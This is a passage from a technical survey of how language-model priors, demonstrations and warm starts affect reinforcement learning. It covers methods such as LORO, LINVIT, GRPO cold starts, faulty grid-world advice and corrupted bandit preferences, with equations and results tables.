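The experiments used six classic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, walking along a cliff edge, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and playing Pong. Each run lasted 150 to 300 episodes, and LORO's total included the ten episodes played by the language model.

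Over five random seeds, LORO needed between a tenth and half as much data as the same kind of learner trained from scratch, and it collected up to four times the cumulative reward. Both learners found the optimal policy in four of the tasks. Neither found it in the other two, but LORO did better there. The language model itself often played poorly, but this made little difference.

Duong and colleagues explain this by assuming that following the language model produces situations and actions that "sufficiently cover an optimal policy". This assumption depends on what the recordings contain rather than how well the teacher scores, so a teacher that loses every game could satisfy it if it makes the right moves at some point. They don't measure coverage directly, but infer it from LORO's success.

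Pretraining stopped helping when the researchers replaced the language model's recordings with recordings of random play or of a reinforcement learner starting from scratch. This rules out the possibility that the 1,000 extra training steps would have produced the gain with any data.

In the other experiment, they skipped the pretraining and mixed the language model's recordings into the data that the learner gathered for itself. This did clearly worse. They suggest that pretraining "overfits" the learner to a small amount of good data, and that overfitting is useful at this scale. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the pretrained learner also discarded the recordings afterwards, while the other learner kept them. LORO's theory also fits the result poorly, because the efficiency guarantee it invokes comes from earlier work on mixing old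 and new data, which is the variant that did worse.

A language model with 0.5 billion parameters was useless. Larger models helped only if they reasoned before acting, and a 32-billion-parameter model was not reliably better than a 7-billion-parameter one. The amount of recorded data rarely mattered. The exception was pole-balancing, where LORO could do worse than starting from scratch, perhaps because the task is so easy that there was little training to save.

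The researchers also helped the language model. For the pendulum, they computed the angle and direction of rotation. For the frozen lake, they gave the model a running record of the reward at each square it had visited, which it needed to solve the task.

### Penalising departures from the language model

LINVIT (Language-INtegrated Value Iteration), which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) introduce in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, builds the KL penalty into the value function itself:

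$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\left\{\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{LLM}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right\}.$$

In each round, the algorithm estimates from its records how the environment responds to each action. It then computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each action's value, which differ most where it has little data. With probability $1-1/H$ at each step of an $H$-step episode, it follows the policy that maximises the optimistic estimate. Otherwise it takes the action with the widest gap between the two estimates. On a ten-step task, this means about one exploratory action per episode, which can be one that the language model would never suggest.

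The accompanying theorem assumes that the divergence between the optimal policy and the language model's, summed over an episode, is at most a finite $\epsilon_{\text{LLM}}$. It sets $\lambda=\epsilon/(2\epsilon_{\text{LLM}})$, where $\epsilon$ is the shortfall from optimal reward that the user will tolerate. The optimal policy then incurs a penalty of at most $\lambda\epsilon_{\text{LLM}}=\epsilon/2$, which leaves the other half of the tolerance for estimation error. A language model closer to optimal allows a smaller $\epsilon_{\text{LLM}}$ and therefore a larger $\lambda$, so the learner relies on the model more.

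In the ten-decision example, this divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prior gets the whole sequence right. It is 13.9 for random choice, 2.2 for the prior that gives each correct option 0.8, and 6.6 if that prior gives one correct option only 0.01. If the prior gives any correct option zero probability, the divergence is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

Zhang and colleagues say that the number of samples their method needs is proportional to this divergence. The theorem as printed doesn't show that. It prescribes

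$$T=\frac{C\,H^6SA^4\log^2(HSA/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, where $S$ and $A$ count the situations and actions, $C$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The divergence doesn't appear. What the theorem does establish is useful in a different way: with enough data, the method gets within $\epsilon$ of optimal even when the language model is a poor guide. The bound is also extremely loose. For ten steps and four actions, $H^6A^4$ alone is 256 million, many times the number of attempts that blind search needs in the example.

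The experiments provide little evidence about how fast LINVIT learns, because they test SLINVIT, a simplified version that drops the estimated model of the environment and the exploration bonus. SLINVIT looks a few steps ahead along the language model's top suggestions and picks the branch with the best combination of estimated value and language-model probability. This search worked well on ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in text, where it completed 97% of 134 tasks. Reflexion, in which a language model learns from written notes on its failures, completed 92.5%. In one task, the language model suggested picking up a towel when the instruction called for a cloth, and looking ahead corrected the mistake.

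### Choosing among the language model's proposals

Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, start from Bayes' rule. If $\mathcal{O}=1$ means that the attempt succeeds, the probability that a successful agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$p(a\mid s,\mathcal{O}=1)\;\propto\;p(\mathcal{O}=1\mid a,s)\;p_{\text{LLM}}(a\mid s).$$

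The language model supplies the second factor and a learned value function stands in for the first. In practice, the language model proposes $k$ actions, usually five, and the agent picks proposal $a_i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha)$. The learning rule changes too. DQN normally updates towards the value of the best available next action, whereas this version considers only the next actions that the language model proposes:

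$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal{C}^k(s')}Q(s',a'),$$

where $\mathcal{C}^k(s')$ is the set of proposals. As $k$ grows, the choice rule approaches the policy that a KL penalty towards the language model would produce, so this method and LINVIT are closer relatives than they look.

The paper's headline result is a reduction of over 90% in the samples needed for offline learning, which uses a fixed data set without further play. The figure comes from one task, making a salad in a text version of the cooking game Overcooked, with at most eight possible actions. The baseline was conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that holds down the estimated values of actions missing from the data. With about 12,000 recorded steps, CQL learned to chop the tomato and lettuce but not to deliver the salad. With the language model's five proposals, CQL usually delivered the salad after training on about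 1,200 steps.

That is a large saving in recorded game steps, but it does not account for the queries to a 14-billion-parameter language model. The learner also still needs the language model's proposals when it acts, so it has not absorbed the prior in the way that a cloned policy does. The best published score, 1.33 out of a possible 1.4 or so, came from plain CQL with about 24,000 steps. The assisted version scored 1.01 with about 1,200 steps and 1.19 with about 3,900, but the researchers did not run it on the larger data sets, so it might have caught up.

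A short list of proposals constrains the agent more strictly than a penalty does. If the language model suggests the right action only one time in a hundred, five independent proposals include it about 5% of the time, and the agent can't select an action that isn't on the list, whatever its value function. Longer lists helped only up to a point on household tasks from ALFWorld, where the agent succeeded 62% of the time with five proposals, 77% with ten and 65% with fifteen. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to actions that were too rare in training for the value function to estimate their value accurately. The approach also requires actions that a language model can name, and *LaGO* (2026) notes that such priors remain limited to text or to coarse sets of discrete actions.

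### Getting a language model to its first reward

When the learner is itself a language model, the arithmetic of rare success shows up in the training algorithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to each prompt and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely. If all $G$ responses fail, their rewards all equal the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With groups of eight and the success rates from the ten-decision example, about 60% of groups contain a success under the prior of 0.8. If the probability of one correct option drops to 0.01, about 1% do, and under random choice fewer than one group in 100,000 does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical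 failures in this kind of training, describes 156 steps on a task that the model never got right. The reward stayed flat because the gradient was zero throughout.

A model can also miss the reward for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as writing a tool call that the software can't parse. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wanted agents to try narrowly authorised tools before resorting to administrator-level ones. In the training simulation, each ordinary tool returned a temporary error the first time, so the agent had to persist. When they applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reward collapsed towards zero and stayed there. After SFT on 1,994 tool-use examples generated with a much larger Qwen model, the model learned steadily under GRPO and came close to the maximum reward.

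Yang and colleagues suspect that the untrained model could not reliably produce valid calls or keep a multi-turn interaction coherent, so nearly all its attempts were useless. Their examples also demonstrated the target behaviour, including retrying after an error, so the comparison doesn't show that format alone made the difference.

Similar failures occur in different tasks. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a model had to build a small database and reason by querying it. Without SFT, it went back to answering from memory, even with a dedicated prompt and a reward for the right format. *InftyThink+* (2026) trains models to summarise their reasoning and continue from the summary, and reports that training collapses without a cold start. *Wan-R1* (2026) reports a similar failure in a maze-solving video model whose initial success rate was close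 to zero.

A warm start isn't always necessary, however. For the search agent in *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), training with and without SFT ended at about the same accuracy, though SFT prevented occasional collapses in which the model began to output garbled commands. In *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model initially scored exactly zero, and GRPO could not improve it until the researchers added a prompt. Instructions can evidently partly substitute for demonstrations when the model already has the underlying ability.

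The imitation stage also doesn't have to be long. In the database experiment, reinforcement learning from early SFT checkpoints started lower but reached a similar final score. The value of more imitation depends on what the examples teach. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) found that a short SFT stage helped at least as much as reinforcement learning alone in teaching a model to use chemistry tools, but its examples showed complete chains of correct calls, not just the format.

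A model can also earn some reward without covering everything that matters. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) deliberately removed many of the high-risk cases from the SFT data for a diagnostic task. The resulting model did well on average but was weak specifically on rare, dangerous cases. Before trying to repair it, the researchers checked whether the model could still sample the missing behaviour. They warn that passing this check makes repair possible but does not guarantee that reward will reinforce that behaviour over others.

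### Teaching a model to backtrack

Beyond formats, demonstrations can supply a way of searching. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, studied backtracking, in which a model notices that it has gone wrong, returns to an earlier step and tries something else. They used three puzzles: Arc 1D, which asks for the rule that transforms a row of coloured cells; Countdown, which asks for a sum that reaches a target number; and Sudoku. Programs wrote solutions with an exact number of wrong turns, each followed by an explicit recovery. The researchers fine-tuned models on these and then applied reinforcement learning. The accuracies for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in per cent, were:

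| Warm-up before reinforcement learning | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| Direct solutions | 90.1 | 38.9 | 14.4 |
| One wrong turn | 86.9 | 69.7 | 0.0 |
| Two wrong turns (five in Sudoku) | 86.1 | 60.8 | 28.9 |
| Three wrong turns (ten in Sudoku) | 84.8 | 32.4 | 0.0 |

In the Countdown column, the model did worse after flawless, direct solutions than with no demonstrations, presumably because such solutions show the answer without showing how to look for it. Solutions with a single mistake and recovery raised accuracy to nearly 70%. The models that learned from them also wrote about 800 tokens per answer, compared with 109 after direct solutions, so part of the gain may come from trying more combinations.

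Without a warm-up, the Sudoku reward stayed at 0.1, the bonus for correct formatting. The model had learned to format its answers but had never solved a board. Because it could not generate correct examples of its own, it needed demonstrations from an outside source.

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. Results from their other models broadly support this, but the zeros in the Sudoku column look more like unstable training than a real effect of the number of wrong turns. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.8% and 28.0% in the same two conditions. Most of the evidence also comes from three puzzles. In a small test on ordinary mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 25.7% after a language model rewrote the solutions to include one error and recovery.

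The researchers also tested whether demonstrations have to be correct. They trained a model on each of eight tasks with reward alone, collected its answers to new problems, and sorted them into correct and incorrect. Starting again from the original model, they ran SFT on either the correct or the incorrect answers, followed by reinforcement learning. On most tasks the incorrect answers had much the same effect as the correct ones, with a logic puzzle called Self Reference as the exception. For a larger model on Countdown, the final scores of the two versions were within three points of each other.

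The incorrect answers can still be useful demonstrations. They came from models that had already improved through reinforcement learning, and a Countdown attempt can contain only correct arithmetic and still miss the target. The learner picks up the layout and general approach from such an example, and reinforcement learning can then correct the remaining errors.

Pairing puzzles with the wrong solutions was much more harmful. Cai and colleagues shuffled their best backtracking examples so that each puzzle came with a well-formed solution to a different puzzle. On Countdown and Arc 1D, reinforcement learning then recovered almost no reward over the first 60 to 80 updates before stalling. The researchers concluded from the model's outputs that it had memorised the false pairings and could not unlearn them through PPO.

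## What flawed advice does to a learner

The puzzle results of Cai and colleagues suggest that the number of mistakes in a teacher's output poorly predicts how much they harm the learner. A better way to find out which mistakes matter is to start with a teacher that makes none and introduce a known error.

### Breaking one skill at a time

Kadkol and Wong did this with the key-door-box puzzle. They started from the optimal RLang program that the language model had written when it could use the full state of the grid. The program divides the task into eight sub-skills:

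| Sub-skill | When the program uses it | Replaced in the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the key | No key in hand, door shut, key not directly ahead | Yes |
| Pick up the key | No key in hand, door shut, key directly ahead | Yes |
| Go to the door | Key in hand, door shut | Yes |
| Open the door | Door directly ahead and shut | Yes |
| Go to a place to drop the key | Key in hand, door open | No |
| Drop the key | Key in hand, door open, agent at that place | No |
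| Go to the box | Box not yet in hand | Yes |
| Pick up the box | Box directly ahead | No |

They replaced the advice for five of these with random actions, one or two at a time, which gave five programs with one fault and ten with two. They trained each learner with five random seeds and compared it with a DQN agent that had no advice. They also ran each faulty program without a learner, because a learner that only copied the program would do no better.

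Some faults hardly mattered. The program's return was about 0.88 when its actions for either picking up the key or opening the door were random. It was 0.56 when the program walked randomly to the door, and only about 0.2 when it walked randomly to the box. Return depends on speed as well as success. To earn 0.9, an agent that always succeeds has to do so in about a ninth of the time allowed. A return of 0.56 could therefore come from an agent that always reaches the box slowly, or from one that is quick but often fails.

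### Two ways to start from the same advice

The first kind of warm start pretrains the learner on the actions in the program's successful episodes. When the program had one fault, the learner's performance collapsed as described in the opening section, then recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by 2 million steps. The learners whose programs had the mildest faults started highest and took longest to fall. The pattern was similar with two faults, but with one pair (picking up the key and going to the box), performance had reached only about 0.2 by the end.

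The size of the agent's memory may have contributed to the collapse. The memory holds 100,000 steps. If it discards the oldest first, as such memories usually do, every demonstration is gone long before returns reach their lowest point. Hester and colleagues' Atari learner, by contrast, kept its demonstrations permanently.

The second kind, value warm start, has five steps:

1. Run the faulty program for 200 episodes and keep them all, including the failures.
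2. Train a policy network to imitate the program, using only the seven-by-seven view that the learner will have.
3. Freeze that network, let it play 200 episodes of its own, and record the discounted reward that followed each step.
4. Train another network, $V(o)$, to predict this reward from the view $o$.
5. Copy $V$ into the learner's Q-network so that every action starts with the same value.

In symbols, steps 3 and 5 are

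$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^k r_{t+k},\qquad Q(o,a)=V(o)\ \text{ for every action } a,$$

where $G_t$ is the target for $V$ and $T$ is the last step of the episode. The imitation in step 2 is necessary because the program reads the whole grid. Its returns would be too optimistic for an agent that has to search for the key.

These learners started near zero because they initially favored no action over another, then improved without collapsing. With most single faults, they reached about 0.9 within 0.5 million steps. Random walking to the door caused only a short delay, but the learner whose teacher walked randomly to the box caught up only near the end of training. Both learners finished well above their teachers.

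When the advice had two faults, most learners reached a high return by 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest, which had to make up for random walking to both the door and the box, levelled off around 0.6, with large differences between seeds. The agent without advice stayed near zero throughout.

The better method therefore lacks the early performance that people often want from a warm start. This doesn't matter in a simulated grid, but half a million clumsy steps on a physical robot could be expensive.

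### Why the value of a situation carries less error

Suppose the agent is holding the key a few squares from the door, and the program tends to turn left there when it should go forward. The agent still reaches the door eventually, so the episode succeeds and enters the training data. Suppose $V$ is 0.50 for the current view, 0.49 for the view after a left turn, and 0.55 for the view one square nearer the door.

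If the learner trains on the program's actions, the data contain left turns and no forward moves. Pretraining sets the value of turning left to about 0.50. It doesn't directly train the value of going forward, so that value is whatever the network happens to output. If it is below 0.50, the agent turns left every time it follows its own estimates and finds the better move only when exploration makes it go forward.

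With value warm start, both actions begin at 0.50. If the agent turns left, the DQN update pulls that action's value towards $0.99\times0.49=0.485$. Going forward now has the higher value, so the agent tries it, and the update pulls its value up towards $0.99\times0.55=0.545$. The agent has found the right move from its own experience, although the program never demonstrated it. The bad habit still lowers $V$, because an agent that dawdles earns less, but the reduction applies equally to every action in that situation, so it doesn't favour the left turn.

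There is an exact result behind this for learners that store their values in a table. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a function $\Phi(s)$ of the situation to every starting value has the same effect as paying the learner a bonus of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

whenever it moves from $s$ to $s'$. An agent cannot profit from such bonuses by going round in a circle, and earlier work by Ng, Harada and Russell had shown that they leave the best policy unchanged. So errors in $\Phi$ can slow the learner down but cannot make a worse policy optimal. The guarantee is weaker for a neural network, where an update for one situation also shifts the values of others.

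Wiewiora also warns that initial values below the true ones can make the search for a first success extremely slow. Value warm start is prone to this because $V$ measures the performance of a flawed imitator, which is normally worse than the best policy. If the teacher almost never succeeds, $V$ is close to zero everywhere and gives the learner no guidance. This may be why the box fault did so much harm. Its program earned only 0.2, so the values contained little information about progress.

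A teacher's mistake can also get into $V$. Suppose a program always gets stuck after picking up the key. Every recorded episode in which the agent holds the key ends in failure, so $V$ marks holding the key as worthless. Random faults don't have this effect, because random actions sometimes succeed. The bad hand-written program that may try the door before fetching the key would be the obvious test, but Kadkol and Wong report no value warm start from it.

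### The advice also steers exploration

Neither experiment isolates the effect of the starting point, because the faulty program keeps choosing some of the learner's actions during training. At first the learner acts at random on a quarter of its steps, follows the program on another quarter, and uses its own estimates on the rest. Over the first fifth of training, the random and program-chosen shares each fall to one step in forty and stay there.

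This help is substantial because the program sees the whole grid and still performs at least six of the eight sub-skills perfectly, so it can lead the agent towards a key outside the agent's view. The agent without advice never gets this help, so some of the warm-started learners' lead over it must come from guided exploration. There is no comparison with an agent that has the guidance but starts with random weights.

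Guidance is less likely to explain the gap between the two warm starts, since both had it. However, the first also discards failed episodes and learns from targets one and ten steps ahead, while the second keeps the failures and learns from complete returns. Kadkol and Wong did not test these differences separately, so copying actions may explain only part of the gap.

### Simulated preferences, with errors added

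Bandit problems are simpler because each choice earns its reward immediately and doesn't affect the next one. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward lost by not making the best choice every time.

In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) introduced warm-starting bandits with preferences simulated by a language model. They asked the model about each pair of options in both orders, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

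In one experiment, the learner chose between four styles of charity email, with GPT-4o simulating the donors. Training on another model's simulated preferences cut regret over the first 1,000 choices by 14% to 17%. In the other, the learner predicted which of two hypothetical Covid-19 vaccines real survey respondents had preferred, and the same kind of training cut regret over the first 1,000 choices by 19% to 20%. With preferences from GPT-3.5, the reduction shrank from 19% after 1,000 real choices to 15% after 2,000 and 8% after all 9,855, partly because an early reduction becomes a smaller share of total regret as the total grows.

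Bayley and colleagues repeated the vaccine experiment with deliberately corrupted preferences. The table shows the percentage reduction in regret, compared with a cold start, for different numbers of simulated choices from GPT-4o. A negative number means the warm start increased regret.

| Share of choices reversed | 1,000 choices | 3,000 choices | 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8 | 10.9 | 11.5 |
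| 30% | 4.2 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 50% | −3.9 | −5.0 | −7.8 |
| 60% | −4.8 | −10.9 | −21.5 |
| 70% | −7.9 | −19.5 | −32.4 |

The data goes from helping the learner to hurting it when between 40% and 50% of the choices are reversed. Adding more data generally helps below that range, where most choices are intact, but makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer once most are reversed.

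Replacing choices at random did no clear harm even at 70%, but the experiment doesn't show that this is safer than reversing them. With two options, a random replacement matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% of the choices makes only about 35% of them wrong. The table suggests that reversing 35% would also leave a small benefit. At equal error rates, the two kinds of corruption are practically the same.

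Reversing exactly half the choices makes them as random as coin tosses, and this harmed the learner, probably because it had trained on thousands of examples in which people's preferences followed no pattern. It started with a confident estimate that the vaccines' features didn't matter, which data from real users then had to correct.

The stronger evidence that systematic error does more harm comes from the leisure-travel survey, where even Qwen 3's uncorrupted answers did a small amount of harm. Bayley and colleagues acknowledge that real language-model errors depend on context, whereas the errors they injected did not. The tipping point is also specific to the vaccine survey. On the immigration survey, even clean preferences from GPT-4o reduced regret by less than 2%, so there was little benefit for errors to remove.

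### The condition for a useful warm start

Bayley and colleagues also worked out when a warm start should beat a cold one. Their learner predicts reward from a weighted sum of features. If $\theta^\star$ holds the true weights and $\theta_0$ the weights it starts with, the prior error is

$$B_0=\sqrt{(\theta_0-\theta^\star)^\top A_0\,(\theta_0-\theta^\star)}.$$

The matrix $A_0$ records how much simulated data the learner has seen for each combination of features, so a mistake counts for more where the learner is more certain. A cold start has all its weights at zero and no simulated data, which makes its error simply the length of $\theta^\star$. The condition is then

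$$B_0^{\text{warm}}<B_0^{\text{cold}}=\lVert\theta^\star\rVert_2 .$$

For warm-starting to help, the prior's error, scaled up by the learner's confidence in it, has to be smaller than the error of knowing nothing. If the simulated data grow tenfold and the gap between $\theta_0$ and $\theta^\star$ stays the same, $B_0$ grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2. A large set of consistently wrong preferences therefore does more damage than a small one.

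The researchers estimated $B_0$ for four language models on each of three surveys. Within each survey, models with smaller errors always gave larger reductions in regret. On the vaccine survey, GPT-4o had an error of 44 and a reduction of 11.5%, while Qwen 3 had an error of 62 and a reduction of 7.1%. The errors can't be compared across surveys, because the travel survey had the lowest errors of the three and warm-starting still caused harm there.

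The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't test the condition, because the researchers never estimated the cold-start side. The condition also compares upper limits on regret, and a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee less regret in practice. Nobody can use the estimate to screen a prior in advance, because it requires the real preferences that the warm start is supposed to replace. The result of a check also may not hold for later versions of the model. Preferences from an early 2025 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cut regret on the immigration survey by 4.0%, while those from a version available that autumn cut it by 0.04%.

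### Delay and permanent loss

How long a learner takes to abandon a wrong prior depends on how confident it is in that prior. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (Shufaro, Benor and Mannor, 2026) derives a lower bound on the reward lost by learners that favour options in order of their estimated probability of being best. Its example is a choice between eight doses of a chemotherapy drug, where the prior gives 80% probability to a dose that is wrong for this patient. If the right dose succeeds 20 percentage points more often, a learner that must be 99% sure of finding it will lose at least as much reward as it would in about 30 rounds on a wrong dose.

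The minimum grows only with the logarithm of the prior's odds. Raising the prior's confidence from 80% to 99% increases the minimum from 30 rounds to 40, and raising it to 99.9999% increases the minimum to 68. A prior that gives all eight doses equal probability still needs 20 rounds, so most of the original 30 would be needed to reach certainty even without a biased prior. The minimum becomes infinite only if the prior gives the right dose zero probability. A real learner could need many more rounds than the minimum, but the formula shows that even an extremely confident mistake need not be permanent.

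Some learners never recover, however. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) gives a simple case with two options that succeed 60% and 50% of the time. The learner has 500 old results for each option, from a related task, and assumes that the better option's success rate has changed by no more than 5 percentage points since then. The outcome depends on that option's old rate:

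- At 58%, the learner concludes that the option could succeed up to 63% of the time. The assumption is correct, and the learner soon settles on the better option.
- At 49%, the limit is 54%. This is too low, but it is still above 50%, so the learner continues to try the better option and finds it. It even does better than a learner without the old results, because they help it to rule out the other option.
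- At 40%, the limit is 45%. The learner now believes that the better option cannot be worth trying, chooses the worse one almost every time, and loses about 0.1 per round indefinitely.

The old data are only somewhat worse in the last case than in the second. The loss is permanent because the learner assumes the data cannot be that wrong and hardly ever tries the better option, so it gathers no evidence against its assumption.

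In the analysis by Bayley and colleagues, the learner guards against this by adding a bonus to options it is uncertain about. The guarantee holds if the multiplier on that bonus is at least the prior error plus a term for ordinary noise. *LLM-PriorCB*, a method that starts a bandit from a language model's reward estimates, has a similar guarantee. A wrong prior widens the range of uncertainty the learner must allow for, but the learner's average regret still falls towards zero. The multiplier is hard to choose without knowing the prior error. Bayley and colleagues fixed theirs at 10, while their estimates of the error ran from 27 to 62, so the guarantee doesn't cover their own experiments.

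Another option is to let the prior fade over time. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes a system that chooses which language model answers each request, starting from a prior equivalent to 1,164 observations. At every step, the system multiplies the weight of all its past evidence, including the prior, by 0.997, which gives it an effective memory of about 333 steps. This reduces the influence of a wrong prior, but useful evidence fades too.

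The grid-world learners have a cruder protection, because they never stop taking occasional random actions. Flawed advice seems to have only delayed most of them. Those that copied a program with a single fault were still improving at 2 million steps, by which time value warm start had brought learners with the same faults to about 0.9. The learner whose teacher walked at random to both the door and the box levelled off around 0.6, and only a longer run could show whether it was stuck or just slow.

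## Why reward favours the strategies the learner starts with

The grid-world learners could recover from bad advice by taking random actions. A language model usually learns only from its own samples, so even a good strategy gets few chances to earn reward if the model rarely uses it.

### A better strategy that starts at 1%

Suppose a model has two ways of solving a type of problem. It takes a shortcut 99% of the time, which earns a reward of 0.7, and uses a better strategy 1% of the time, which earns 1.0. The model keeps a score $\theta_i$ for each strategy, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

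$$p_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to raise the average reward, $\bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j$. A small increase in $\theta_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_ip_j$. The combined effect on the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_i}=p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i-\sum_{j\neq i}p_ip_j\,r_j=p_i(r_i-\bar r).$$

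The bracket measures how much more reward the strategy earns than average, and the factor in front is how often the model uses that strategy. Here the average reward is 0.703, so the gradient on the better strategy is 0.01 × 0.297 = 0.00297. If the model used both strategies equally often, the gradient would be 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, about 25 times as large, even though the better strategy earns 0.3 more in both cases.

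With exact gradients, this only delays the better strategy. At a step size of 1, it takes about 180 updates to reach 50%, compared with about 22 if it had started at 10% and about 1,700 if it had started at 0.1%.

Real training has to estimate the gradient from samples. If GRPO draws eight responses per problem, only $1-0.99^8=7.7\%$ of groups contain the better strategy. The rest provide no learning signal, because all eight responses earn 0.7. When one response uses the better strategy, GRPO gives it a score of about 2.6 and the other seven about −0.4. These scores would be the same if the gap in reward were 0.003 instead of 0.3, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success strongly, but it can take a long time to sample one. A strategy with a probability of one in a million would appear in one group in 125,000.

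The better strategy can also fall further behind the shortcut if the model has a third option. Suppose half of its responses are useless and earn nothing, and the other half are split 99 to 1 as before. The average reward is now about 0.35, so both working strategies are above average. But the gradient is 0.17 on the shortcut and 0.003 on the better strategy, so the shortcut's lead grows even though it earns less. This trend reverses only when the useless responses have almost disappeared.

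Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, similarly argue that when a language model has several correct solutions to a problem, training most reinforces the one that was most likely at the start. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but its pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. Most of their other tests showed the same pattern, though on one set of competition problems the 7B model improved on both measures.

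A language model also differs from the two-strategy example because it uses the same weights for different problems. An update on one response changes the probability of another roughly in proportion to how well their gradients align. Nguyen and colleagues found that, as training went on, learning to solve some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. Reasoning in plain language was initially more accurate than reasoning in code on the training problems and less accurate on Minerva, but the model moved towards plain language on both. A strategy can therefore disappear from problems where it works best because it does worse on the training problems.

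### Where a KL penalty sets the limit

More samples and longer training help only if the training objective favours the better strategy in the first place. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes the KL penalty described earlier, with the starting model $\pi_0$ as the reference, so the objective for each problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

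where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, no small shift of probability between responses can help. That requires

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)=\lambda$$

for every response, where $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy under this objective is the starting policy reweighted by reward. In the example, the odds of the better strategy against the shortcut start at 1 to 99, and reweighting multiplies them by $e^{0.3/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.05$, the multiplier is about 400, and the optimal policy uses the better strategy 80% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is about 20, so even a perfectly trained model would use the better strategy only 17% of the time.

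This problem differs from a failure to explore and has a different remedy. Lowering $\beta$ moves the optimum, which extra samples can't do. When $\beta=0.01$ and a better strategy starts with a probability of one in a million, the optimum gives that strategy practically all the probability. But a model that never samples the strategy won't reach that optimum, and lowering $\beta$ further won't help. That model needs more attempts or some demonstrations.

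The calculation assumes that every shortcut response earns 0.7. Many trainers instead give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the result depends on how the shortcut's successes are spread across problems. If the shortcut solves a given problem on 70% of attempts, the optimal policy can keep the successful attempts and drop the others. It multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, however the model reached it, so the better strategy ends at about 1.4% even when $\beta$ is tiny. If the shortcut instead solves 70% of problems every time and the rest never, the better strategy becomes dominant on the rest, provided $\beta$ is small and the model samples that strategy. A reward for right answers therefore does little to move a model away from a shortcut on problems where the shortcut sometimes works.

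### Forward, backward and mixed demonstrations

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested how much the starting strategies matter in a controlled setting. The problems used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, wrapping around at 11. Each problem gave the numbers scrambled names such as "e7", so the model could not rely on ordinary arithmetic. In an evaluation problem, the model is given a starting number and a list of operations and must find the result. In an inversion problem, it is given the result and must find the starting number.

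The model can reason about either kind of problem forward or backward. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which is easy for evaluation problems, but on inversion problems the model has to carry an unknown $x$ through the whole calculation. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from last to first, which is easy for inversion problems and awkward for evaluation problems.

The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a small Qwen model on about 2,000 solved problems of two to five steps. One version was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on an even mixture. All three scored about 80% on new problems of the same length. The two single-method versions solved nearly all the problems that suited their method and roughly 55% to 65% of those that suited the other. The mixed version picked a method at random, so it often used the less suitable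 one.

GRPO then trained each version on problems of six to nine steps. Accuracy on problems of that length, in per cent, was:

| Demonstrations | Before GRPO | After GRPO | After: evaluation | After: inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0 | 58.3 | 99.3 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 24.5 | 50.8 | 11.6 | 96.0 |
| Mixed | 47.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 | 94.1 |

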